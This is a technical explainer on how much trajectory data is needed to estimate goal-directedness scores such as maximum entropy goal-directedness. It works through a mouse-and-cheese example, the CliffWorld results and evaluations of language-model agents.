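# How Much Trajectory Data Is Needed to Measure Goal-Directedness

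## The question and the data

A goal-directedness score measures how well the pursuit of some goal explains the behaviour of a system, such as an animal, a robot or a computer program. The score is high if an observer who assumes the goal can predict the system's actions much better than by guessing. Definitions of such scores usually take the system's complete rule of behaviour as known, but observers seldom know it and must estimate the score from a finite number of recordings. How many recordings they need depends on whether they know the goal or must search for it, where in the environment they can collect data, and how large that environment is.

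*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a mouse as its running example. The mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. It can tell which side the cheese is on, moves one way, and gets the cheese or misses it. On the paper's measure, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does so scores 0.69 (ln 2), and one that moves at random scores 0. Scores are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

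Those figures take the 80% as given. Now let an observer watch ten runs and treat the observed frequency as the true one. The 80% mouse goes towards the cheese in all ten runs with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11, and the observer then reports 0.69 instead of 0.19. The random mouse causes trouble too. With probability 0.11 it goes towards the cheese at least eight times, or away from it at least eight times, and the observer reports 0.19 or more for an animal with no goal at all. (Both directions count because the measure treats consistent avoidance of the cheese as no less goal-directed than consistent pursuit.)

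### The terms, applied to the mouse

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model of sequential choice with S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The mouse chooses between two actions in one of two states (cheese left or cheese right), and the horizon is one step. MacDermott and colleagues also give a longer version in which the cheese is at the far end of the grid and the mouse smells and moves twice, so H = 2.

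A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, such as moving towards the cheese with probability 0.8. A *trajectory* is one recorded run of states and actions, for example "cheese left, moved left, got the cheese", and n is the number of independent trajectories. A *reward function* assigns a value to each step, and the *return* is the sum of those values over a trajectory. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, a mouse that gets it 80% of the time has an expected return of 0.6. Papers on goal-directedness often call the reward function a "utility function". *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from behaviour, such as working out from a mouse's moves that it wants the cheese.

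The *log-likelihood* of a set of recordings under a model is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the recorded actions. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese in eight of ten runs. A model that assigns this move probability 0.8 has a log-likelihood of 8 ln 0.8 + 2 ln 0.2 = −5.00, while random guessing has 10 ln 0.5 = −6.93. The gap is 1.93 nats, or 0.19 per run, which is the score from above.

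Randomness in the environment cancels out of this gap. In *TRAIL-IRL*, a paper on sorting animal tracks by the preferences behind them, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) write the probability of a trajectory as the probability of the starting state multiplied, for each step, by the probability of the action under the policy and the probability of the next state. Two policies in the same environment differ only in the action probabilities, so only those remain after the subtraction.

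*Entropy* is the expected value of minus the log-probability of the action taken. It is 0.50 nats for the 80% mouse, 0.69 for the random one and 0 for the one that never errs. *Causal entropy* is the sum of these terms over several steps, each computed given the state the system has reached. A *soft-optimal policy* is the most random policy that reaches a given expected return. It prefers better actions but doesn't always take the best one. A *rationality parameter* β sets the strength of this preference, from random choice at zero to optimal choice at infinity. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure of MacDermott and colleagues, is the per-trajectory gap just computed, using the soft-optimal policy that best predicts the actions. For the 80% mouse, that policy has β = ln 2.

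*Sample complexity* is the number of samples that suffices, or that any method needs, to keep the error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. By Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on averages), 738 runs of the mouse suffice to estimate the frequency of moves towards the cheese to within 0.05 with probability 0.95. A guarantee for the goal-directedness score requires a further step.

### The score, the reward function and the set of rewards

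IRL is used to infer the goal that a system is optimising, represented as a table of rewards with an entry for each state and action. MacDermott and colleagues instead measure the extent to which the system can be seen as optimising a goal, which is a single number. Much of the theory of IRL deals with the feasible reward set, the region in the space of all such tables that contains every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. Data that are good for estimating one of these are not necessarily good for estimating the others.

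An observer can know the score exactly without knowing the reward function. The mouse behaves the same way whether cheese is worth ±1 with β = ln 2 or ±10 with a tenth of that β. Zhu and colleagues, who use temperature (the inverse of β), prove more generally that multiplying reward and temperature by the same constant leaves the policy unchanged. No amount of data could determine the scale, which they fix by convention.

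Even the exact reward function does not determine the goal-directedness score. Zhu and colleagues describe two shoppers who want to reach the same electronics store. One walks straight there, while the other keeps turning into side corridors. Both have the same reward, but the second shopper's behaviour is harder to predict from it.

Small errors in the reward can also change the score a lot. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, imagine someone who always eats a muffin when cake and soup are also on offer. If the true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and 0 for the soup, the optimal policy is always to eat the muffin, and the score is ln 3, about 1.10 nats. Suppose an observer estimates 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, an error of 0.01 in each. The cake is now the best choice under the estimated reward, no value of β gives the muffin a probability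 above 0.49, and the score drops to 0.38 nats.

The feasible reward set is the same for the 80% mouse and the random mouse, although the 80% mouse scores 0.19 and the random mouse scores 0. A policy that mixes two actions is optimal only if both are equally good, so for both mice the set contains only reward functions that assign equal reward to getting the cheese and missing it.

A construction from a proof by Lazzati and colleagues gives an example of the opposite case, in which the feasible set changes a lot and the score barely changes. The system makes one choice between two actions in one of S states. In every state, the first action earns a reward θ between −1 and 1, and the other earns zero. If the system always takes the first action, every θ from 0 to 1 fits. If it deviates in a single state, only θ = 0 fits. With 1,000 equally likely states and θ = 1 as the known goal, that one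 deviation moves MEG from 0.693 to 0.685. An observer therefore has to find the one odd state to get the feasible set right, but can miss it and still estimate the score closely.

This suggests that the score may sometimes take less data to estimate. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2018) provides a precedent from statistics. It considers labelled data points with d coordinates and estimates how much of the variation in the labels the best linear predictor explains. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this takes on the order of √d samples, while finding the predictor itself takes on the order of d.

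Let w be the best predictor, with each of the d coordinates scaled to variance 1. For two different data points (x, y) and (x′, y′), the product y·y′·⟨x, x′⟩ has expectation ‖w‖², which is the explained variance. A sample of n points contains about n²/2 pairs, each with noise of order √d, so the average over pairs has an error of order √d/n while n is below d. The observer therefore learns the length of w but very little about its direction.

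A similar saving appears in contextual bandits, which are one-step decision problems where the best action depends on observed features. *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) cites an earlier result that, with K actions, about K√d/ε² samples are enough to estimate the value of the best policy, compared with d/ε² for learning a good policy. That result needs Gaussian features with known covariances. Kong and Valiant likewise prove that the saving disappears if nothing restricts the covariance or the size of w. Nobody seems to have extended either result to goal-directedness in an MDP, so they suggest only that a similar saving may be possible there.

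### What the observer can see and do

When the full policy is known, there is no sampling problem. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes the computation for simulated people whose policy the experimenters wrote. The experimenters pick the β whose soft-optimal policy has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one, meaning the smallest expected shortfall in log-likelihood. This is a search over one number, and the only error is numerical.

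An observer with recorded trajectories has to estimate action probabilities from frequencies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) estimates the policy of language models that navigate grids by computing the relative frequency of each action in each cell, over all available trajectories on a given grid. This method gives no estimate for cells that no trajectory enters.

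MacDermott and colleagues say that averaging over trajectories gives an unbiased and consistent estimate of MEG. The estimate is unbiased if the model policy is fixed in advance, but it comes out somewhat too high if the observer picks β on the same runs. They also say in their limitations section that one cannot compute MEG from observational data alone. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns averaging over what the system did, while the second concerns working out what a soft-optimal policy would have done. For that, the observer needs the value of each action, including its later consequences, and recordings contain only the consequences of actions that the system took. For the one-step mouse the consequences are obvious, but in a longer problem the observer needs a known model of the environment or a simulator in which to run other policies.

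The *generative model* gives the observer the most access of any setting in the theoretical literature. The observer can choose any state and step and get a sampled action from the system, or choose a state, step and action and get a sampled next state. In the mouse example, the observer can put the cheese on the left as often as they like. Lazzati and colleagues contrast this with a forward model, where every run begins at an ordinary starting state and the observer can reach other states only by following some policy.

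If the system visits a state in one run out of a hundred, collecting fifty observations of its behaviour there takes about 5,000 ordinary runs, compared with fifty calls to a generative model.

Papers differ in what they count as a "sample". Zhu and colleagues count whole trajectories. Lazzati and colleagues, in their lower bounds for the feasible set, count single calls to the generative model, with separate totals for the system's actions and the environment's transitions. A trajectory of H steps contains H transitions, but it isn't equivalent to H calls, because successive states depend on one another and the observer didn't choose them.

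The length of trajectories also matters separately from their number. Zhu and colleagues simulated agents with two possible rewards and two temperatures on a grid of 80 cells, using 50 to 300 trajectories of 10 to 2,000 steps. When trajectories had only ten steps, adding more of them improved the reward estimates but did little to help identify which reward and temperature had produced a given trajectory. Longer trajectories improved both.

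### The missing theorem

As far as literature searches show, no published theorem gives the number of trajectories that is enough, or that any method needs, to estimate MEG or a similar goal-directedness score to within ε.

The closest related work, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020), gives a yes-or-no test for optimal behaviour in stopping problems, where a decision maker collects noisy evidence about a hidden fact and chooses when to stop and act. The observer knows the hidden fact and sees the final action in at least two environments with different costs. The decision maker passes as optimal if some set of costs would make its behaviour in each environment at least as good there as its behaviour from the other environments.

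Their finite-sample theorem bounds the chance of a wrong verdict. With K trials for each of X hidden facts in each of M environments, the bound is a prefactor times exp(−ρK/(XM)), where ρ is the smallest squared change in the recorded action frequencies that would reverse the verdict. Borderline cases therefore need more trials than clear ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a similar test for noisy measurements of a radar's responses and bounds the probability of rejecting a true utility maximiser.

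Neither test measures how goal-directed an agent is, and an optimal agent may not have a high MEG. A mouse with a poor nose that always follows what it smells might go the right way only 80% of the time. The stopping test allows for imperfect senses, so this mouse could pass as optimal, but its MEG, which is computed from the true position of the cheese, is 0.19.

Parts of the question still have answers. For one known goal and a model policy fixed in advance, the estimate is an average over n independent trajectories, so ordinary bounds on averages apply if the log-likelihood of a single trajectory is bounded. Fitting β or choosing among many candidate goals adds an error that the theory of maximum likelihood and model selection can handle. IRL results give the amount of data needed to estimate the reward function or the feasible set, but the muffin eater example is a reason not to treat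 them as guarantees for the score. Lower bounds from IRL don't automatically apply to the score either. Even if finding the feasible set provably requires at least S calls, estimating the score might take far fewer.

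## Scores defined for a fully known policy

An observer who knows a system's policy exactly still has to choose how to turn it into a score for goal-directedness. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how well a goal predicts the system's actions. Other scores measure how many different goals the policy would be optimal for, or how often the system does what an optimal policy would do. These scores differ even for mice, and computing them requires different information.

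### The definition of MEG

MEG starts from a set of model policies. For every expected return that some policy can reach under a given reward function, MacDermott and colleagues include the soft-optimal policy, because it assumes the least beyond the return itself. The resulting set covers every level of competence, from perfect pursuit of the goal to perfect avoidance. MEG is the gain over random guessing of whichever member best predicts the system's actions:

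MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ_t ( ln π_β(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/A) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, the expectation is over the trajectories that π produces, and the sum is over the H steps. The maximum can be taken over β because in an MDP each reachable return has exactly one soft-optimal policy, and that policy is π_β for some β between −∞ and ∞.

Computing π_β takes one pass backwards through the steps. At the last step, the value Q_H(s, a) of an action is its expected reward. At each earlier step,

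Q_t(s, a) = E [ r_t + (1/β) ln Σ_a′ exp(β Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)) ]

and the policy chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q_t(s, a)). Ordinary planning would use the value of the best next action. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a softened version of that maximum, suited to an agent that will go on choosing imperfectly.

Suppose the cheese is two moves away, the mouse earns +1 if it gets there in two moves and −1 otherwise, and β = ln 2. After a correct first move, going on has weight e^β = 2 and turning back has weight e^−β = 0.5, so the model mouse goes on with probability 0.8. After a wrong first move, the mouse can't reach the cheese in time, so both actions have weight 0.5 and the model mouse picks one at random. The weights add up to 2.5 after a correct first move and 1 after a wrong one. These sums become the weights of the two first moves, so the model mouse starts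 in the right direction with probability 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. This is lower than the 0.8 for the second move because the mouse may still turn back after a correct first move.

For the one-step mouse, the model policy goes towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β). This probability is 0.8 when e^(2β) = 4, so the 80% mouse's score of 0.19 comes from β = ln 2. For the mouse that never errs, β must be infinite.

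In general, an algorithm has to search for β. The gradient of the predictive gain with respect to β is the system's expected return minus that of π_β, so the search raises β as long as the system's expected return is higher. The gain is concave in β, so any local maximum is also a global one. For an optimal policy, β grows without limit, and the computed score only approaches its true value.

MacDermott and colleagues don't state the following consequence, but it takes only a few lines to derive. The log-probability ln π_β(a | s) equals β Q_t(s, a) minus the log-sum at s. Add these terms along a trajectory, take the expectation, and everything cancels except the rewards and the log-sum at the start:

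MEG(π) = max over β of [ β J(π) − E ln Σ_a exp(β Q_1(s_1, a)) ] + H ln A

where J(π) is the system's expected return. The policy enters only through J(π), so two policies with the same expected return have the same MEG for that goal, however differently they behave. A mouse that always goes the right way when the cheese is on the left, and 60% of the time when it is on the right, gets the cheese in 80% of runs and scores 0.19 as well. A mouse that always goes left is completely predictable, but it gets the cheese half the time and scores 0.

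Equivalently, MEG is the entropy of random behaviour minus the highest entropy compatible with the system's return. For the 80% mouse, this is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19.

### Bounds, scale and sign

For a horizon of H steps and A actions, MEG lies between 0 and H ln A. A uniformly random policy scores 0, and a policy that is uniquely optimal reaches the upper bound. The bound grows with the horizon, so with four actions, a score of 5 nats is close to the maximum over four steps (5.5) but less than a tenth of it over forty (55.5). MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a longer problem can provide more evidence.

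Multiplying the reward by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. Maximizing over β offsets any change of scale. Suppose the observer instead fixed β at 1, as in standard maximum causal entropy IRL with a given reward, the method from which MEG derives. With cheese worth ±1, the expected log-probability for the perfect mouse would be −0.13, and doubling the reward would raise it to −0.018. For the 80% mouse, the same doubling would lower it from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing.

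The multiplier can be negative, so avoiding the cheese counts as much as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues justify this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the performance is an accident. To distinguish pursuit from avoidance, they suggest subtracting the random policy's return from the system's return and multiplying MEG by the sign of the result.

If a system cannot influence a reward at all, its MEG for that reward is 0, because all policies earn the same return and the model set contains only random behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that this case is difficult for behavioural definitions, because when a mouse cannot reach the cheese, random wandering becomes indistinguishable from pursuit of the cheese. MEG gives both a 0, so it avoids calling the wandering mouse goal-directed, but it also gives a 0 to a mouse that repeatedly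 throws itself at the glass in front of the cheese.

### When the goal is unknown

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what the goal is. For this case, MacDermott and colleagues define MEG as the highest score achieved by any member of a class of reward functions. The class can be all reward functions of some chosen *target variables*. If the target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three cases matter: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent. The choice of target variables can change the score drastically.

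One of their theorems limits how far ahead the observer has to look. If the system's decisions affect a distant target only through some intermediate variables, its MEG for those variables is at least as high as its MEG for the target. The proof gives each intermediate outcome a reward equal to the expected reward of what follows from it. Every policy has the same expected return under both rewards, so the soft-optimal policies for the distant goal are also soft-optimal for a nearer one. For example, a system that is goal-directed towards next week's state is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's, provided tomorrow's state includes every variable through which the system can affect next week's.

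For a large class, such as rewards computed by a neural network, the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters and β together. The predictive gain then need not be concave, so the search can stop at a local maximum. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that the algorithm gives, in general, a lower bound on MEG.

### The CliffWorld experiments

They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one extra square up. Each step earns +10 on a goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. The known-reward score uses this reward. The unknown-reward score searches over functions of the agent's square, represented by a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Its values are means over several runs.

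In one experiment they enlarged the goal region from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time:

| Goal squares | Known reward | Unknown reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-reward score falls by about half as the goal grows, because more policies do well with a larger goal and doing well is then weaker evidence of having one. The score rises slightly at the end, from 16.8 to 18.9. The unknown-reward score barely changes. The optimal policy keeps heading for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its actions better than the reward it was built for.

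In the first row, the unknown-reward score is the lower of the two, which cannot be right for the true maximum. A network of that size should be able to represent the actual reward on 40 squares, at least closely, so the best member of the class should score about 37.8 or more. Each completed run gives only a lower bound on the maximum, and the search fell short by 3.5 nats on average. Sampling did not cause this shortfall, since the policy was known exactly. The best run would have been a tighter estimate than the mean. The other unknown-reward scores may also be too low, by unknown amounts.

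The other experiment used *ε-greedy* policies, which act at random with probability ε at each step and otherwise take the best action:

| ε | Known reward | Unknown reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
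| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should, but two results in the known-reward column are odd. A policy that acts at random in a tenth of the steps scores only 2.4 nats, whereas the optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8. The score also rises between ε = 0.8 and ε = 0.9.

The dependence on expected return may explain both. A random step beside a cliff can lose a lot of reward, so a little noise may remove much of the return while leaving the behaviour regular enough for some other reward to predict it well. With a lot of noise, an agent that keeps drifting along the cliff might get a lower return than one that moves at random, and MEG counts a worse-than-random return as goal-directed. This is a guess, because the tables omit the returns of these policies.

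### How many goals the policy would serve

MEG looks for the single best goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, consider a policy goal-directed if it is optimal, or nearly so, for many reward functions, particularly sparse ones. They work with deterministic policies, which list one action for each state, so A^S policies exist. They compare three ways of drawing one at random:

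- Draw the policy directly, with all A^S equally likely.
- Draw a reward between −1 and 1 for every state or transition, then take an optimal policy for it.
- Do the same, but give rewards to only k randomly chosen states or transitions and leave the others at or near zero.

Call the probabilities of drawing a given policy π in these ways P_random(π), P_reward(π) and P_sparse(π). The basic score is

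G(π) = P_reward(π) / P_random(π) = P_reward(π) · A^S

and Xu and Rivera also use P_sparse/P_random and P_sparse/P_reward. The last ratio is high for policies that suit sparse rewards in particular, which should favour planning far ahead. To cover imperfect agents, they allow policies whose return is within some margin of the optimum.

The score G depends heavily on how the observer draws the rewards. The one-step mouse, for example, has four deterministic policies: towards the cheese, away from it, always left and always right. If the reward depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, half of all random rewards favour getting it and half favour missing it. "Towards" and "away" then each have P_reward = 1/2 and G = 2, while "always left" has G = 0. If each combination of cheese position and move instead has its own independent reward, all four policies are equally likely to be optimal,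 and each has G = 1.

G can also disagree with MEG. A policy that is uniquely optimal for one unusual reward function, and for hardly any other, has the maximum MEG for that reward but a G close to 0.

Nobody can enumerate all reward functions, so estimating G requires sampling them. The number of sampled rewards, m, is a second sample size, separate from the number of trajectories, n. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 4^10, or about a million, policies, and a policy with G = 100 has P_reward ≈ 1/10,500. Estimating P_reward by counting with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 × 10,500, or a million, sampled rewards, and the observer has to solve an MDP for each. With 20 states and the same G, the estimate takes about a trillion sampled rewards.

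A side experiment by Xu and Rivera on MDPs with unstructured random transitions had this limit. They drew 10,000 rewards, solved for the optimal policies and found them spread roughly uniformly, with the most common policy occurring one to three times. If these MDPs had 10 states and 4 actions, like those in their main experiment, the result rules out a small set of dominant policies. But a single policy with G = 100 would have appeared only about once, so the experiment could not have distinguished it from the others.

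To avoid counting, they train a classifier. They generate equally many policies in two of the three ways and train it to tell which way produced a given policy. If q is the probability it assigns to "optimal for a random reward", Bayes' rule gives

q = P_reward / (P_reward + P_random), and therefore G = q / (1 − q).

The classifier can generalise from policies it has seen to others, which counting cannot do. But when q is close to 1, small errors in q become large errors in G. The score is 49 at q = 0.98 and 99 at q = 0.99. Xu and Rivera anticipate this kind of numerical problem and propose multiplying ratios between neighbouring ways of sampling, such as P_sparse/P_reward and P_reward/P_random, instead of estimating one extreme ratio directly.

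Their main experiment used 10,000 deterministic MDPs with 10 states and 4 actions, in which the agent could always stay in place. They solved half of the MDPs and assigned random policies to the rest. The most predictive feature was whether a policy stays in place, followed by the number of states it keeps within reach. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a neural network did no better than logistic regression. The same methods could not distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense rewards.

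In a larger test, Xu and Rivera used a simulated taxi with 500 states and 6 actions. They trained 50 policies on dense random rewards and 50 on rewards in 1% of the states, each for 10,000 episodes. Graph neural networks learned to distinguish the two groups, but their ratings hardly changed when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in other taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Xu and Rivera take this as evidence that the classifiers were measuring something other than goal-directedness, perhaps how often a policy stays put. Low error on the training task is therefore weak evidence that the estimate of G is good.

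They also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, with a training signal from all tokens, ten random tokens, or one random token per sequence. A classifier applied to the models' internal activations put the models in the right order on a second dataset. This experiment is a looser analogue of the definition because it involves no sampled rewards or optimal policies.

An observer with enough computing power can make m as large as they like, but computing G also requires knowing the policy's action in every state, including states that no recorded trajectory enters. Orseau and colleagues' "agents and devices" method makes a similar comparison on a sequence of observed actions.

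### Agreement with an optimal policy

To calculate the simplest scores, researchers assume a goal, compute an optimal policy for it and measure how often the system's actions are optimal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies such a score to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, which had to reach a goal square on grids it could see in full. The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. The share was 100% on open grids and 66.6% in mazes.

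The model is probably worse at navigating mazes, rather than less goal-directed in them. As a check, a small network was trained to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. That share probably overstates how many mistakes come from a wrong picture, because the reconstruction identified only about 70% of the cells correctly and some wrong moves will match it by luck. Still, much of what looks like a lack of goal-directedness seems to come from an inaccurate picture of the grid.

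A count of optimal moves also does not show the direction of the mistakes. In one variant of the task, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model made 97.2% optimal moves, but three quarters of its mistakes were moves towards the useless key.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available capabilities for a given goal and measure it by

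GD = (J(π) − J(random)) / (J(best with the same ability) − J(random))

Random performance scores 0. A system that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if they are so limited that it performs badly. A score above 1 means the observer has underestimated the system's abilities.

The difficulty is finding out what the system could achieve if it tried. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a standard error of 10% of the block's height. In a subtask, it only has to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues record its errors in the subtask. They then simulate the full task 10,000 times, each time adding errors drawn from this record to the true heights and stacking the two blocks that look tallest. The average height of the simulated towers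 is what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully in the full task as in the subtask.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a prescribed arrangement but no better than other models when they also had to work out the arrangement, and this gap lowered their scores. The Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same subtasks in one long conversation, so longer contexts did not explain most of the shortfall.

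Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to score slightly below 1 on the tasks that involved measuring, but Everitt and colleagues could not be certain because the sampling error was too large, even with 30 runs per setting and a known goal.

The score also depends on the assumption that performance on the subtasks shows the limit of the model's ability, and more runs wouldn't test this. If a model also makes little effort on the subtasks, it will look less able than it is, and its score will be too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks demand less goal-directedness than long tasks. They also point out that a low score for the prompted goal may reflect another goal, such as a trained preference for short answers.

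The difference between the scores is easiest to see in the one-step mouse example, with cheese worth ±1. In the table below, the mouse with the poor nose again follows what it smells, and the other mice smell perfectly.

| Mouse | Optimal moves | MEG (nats) | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gets the cheese | 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| Gets it 80% of the time through carelessness | 80% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Gets it 80% of the time because of a poor nose | 80% | 0.19 | 1 |
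| Moves at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0% | 0.69 | −1 |

Only GD distinguishes the careless mouse from the one with a poor nose, and it does so because the observer has tested the nose separately. MEG could also distinguish them if the observer recorded what each mouse smelled. The mouse with the poor nose would then score 0.69, because it always takes the best action given what it smells.

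### What each score needs

| Score | About the behaviour | About the environment | About the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG, known goal | Action probabilities, or just the expected return | Dynamics, to compute soft-optimal policies | One reward function |
| MEG, unknown goal | Action probabilities, or just the expected visits to each state | Dynamics, as above | A class of reward functions |
| Xu and Rivera | The action in every state | Dynamics, to compute optimal policies | A way of drawing random rewards |
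| Share of optimal moves | Action frequencies in the states the system visits | Dynamics, to find the optimal actions | One reward function |
| Everitt and colleagues | Average returns on the task, results on subtasks | A simulation that combines the subtask results | One return, and a task that splits into subtasks |

The entry on visits assumes that the rewards depend only on the state. The expected return is then the sum, over all states, of the state's reward times its expected number of visits, so MEG depends on the policy only through these expected visit counts.

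The shortcut through returns or visits works only if the observer's model of the dynamics is correct. The cancellation behind it requires the recursion to use the true next-state probabilities, the same ones that generated the trajectories. If the model is wrong, averaging the log-probabilities of the recorded actions can give a different score from inserting the average return into the formula, however many trajectories the observer has.

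## Estimating the score for one known goal

An observer who knows the goal and the dynamics but has only n recorded trajectories can estimate MEG by averaging over them. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased and consistent, although choosing β on the same trajectories biases it upwards. They give no standard error or sample size for it. Calculations below without a cited source are original and derived from the definition of MEG and standard statistics.

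### Why fitting β raises the score

Suppose the observer fixes β = ln 2 before watching a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Each run then contributes ln 0.8 + ln 2 = 0.47 if the mouse goes towards the cheese and ln 0.2 + ln 2 = −0.92 if it doesn't. The expected contribution is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19, which is the mouse's MEG, so the average over any number of runs is an unbiased estimate of MEG.

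This works because ln 2 happens to be the best β for this mouse. For a mouse that moves at random, the same β gives an expected contribution of −0.22, although that mouse's MEG is 0. In general, fixing β in advance gives an unbiased estimate of how well the model policy with that β predicts the actions. The quantity being estimated is at most MEG.

An observer who doesn't know the best β will choose the β with the highest average in the data. The average at the truly best β has expectation MEG, and the highest average is at least as high in every sample. The expected highest average is therefore at least MEG, and it is higher if the best-fitting β varies from sample to sample.

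If we watch a random mouse ten times, it goes towards the cheese exactly five times with probability 0.25, and it scores 0 only in that case. It scores 0.02 if it goes towards the cheese six or four times, 0.08 if seven or three, and 0.19 if eight or two. Its average score over all possible outcomes is 0.053, although its true score is 0. For the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the average score from ten runs is 0.25, although its true score is 0.19.

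Both errors are close to 1/(2n), which is 0.05 for ten runs. Near its peak, the average log-likelihood is roughly a parabola in β. Sampling noise adds a slope to this parabola, which raises the peak by the slope squared divided by twice the curvature. If the system is soft-optimal and the environment isn't random, the variance of the added slope is the curvature divided by n, so the expected rise is 1/(2n). This is 0.005 for a hundred runs and vanishes as n grows, which is why the estimate is still consistent.

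The observer can also choose β on one half of the runs and average the log-likelihood over the other half. This makes the result too low on average instead of too high. But if the mouse makes no mistakes in the first half, the best-fitting β is infinite, and a single mistake in the second half gives a score of minus infinity. With ten runs in the first half, the 80% mouse makes no mistakes there with probability 0.11, so the observer needs to set an upper limit on β in advance.

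### One mean is enough

MEG depends on the system's policy only through its expected return. To see how this relates to entropy, let π_β be the soft-optimal policy that best predicts the system. Its expected return is the same as the system's, since otherwise a different β would predict better. Now take any other policy with this return. The expected log-probability that π_β assigns to that policy's actions is the same as for its own actions, because this number depends only on the return. But no model predicts a policy's actions better than the policy's own probabilities do. The other policy's entropy is therefore at most that of π_β, and so

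MEG = H ln A − (the largest causal entropy of any policy with the same expected return).

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the more general problem that IRL solves, which is to find the most random policy that reproduces the averages of several features of the observed behaviour. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers of these constraints. MEG has a single feature, the return, and β is its multiplier. Gleave and Toyer also explain that the entropy has to be causal because the ordinary entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it would favour actions with uncertain outcomes.

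The Lagrange multiplier β gives the rate at which the optimum changes as the constraint moves, so if the expected return rises by a small amount x, MEG changes by about βx. An observer who knows the dynamics therefore only has to estimate one mean, the expected return, and compute the score from it.

The number of trajectories needed does not depend directly on the number of states S, because the observer doesn't need to estimate the policy in each state. Two environments with the same β and the same spread of returns require the same number of trajectories, even if one has 40 states and the other a million. The larger environment does take more computing, and its returns may well be more spread out.

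An observer who estimates the policy state by state needs far more data. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses action frequencies in each cell of a grid to compute the entropy of a model's policy and its divergence from an optimal policy. Suppose someone scored an agent by H ln A minus the entropy of its estimated policy. Some actions will be more frequent than others by chance, so the estimated entropy would be too low in every state. For a random agent that visits all states many times, the score would be too high by about S(A − 1)/(2n). With 40 squares and four moves, that is 60/n, or 120 times the error from fitting β. The score would also differ from MEG, since a mouse that always goes left would get the maximum score of H ln A but has a MEG of 0.

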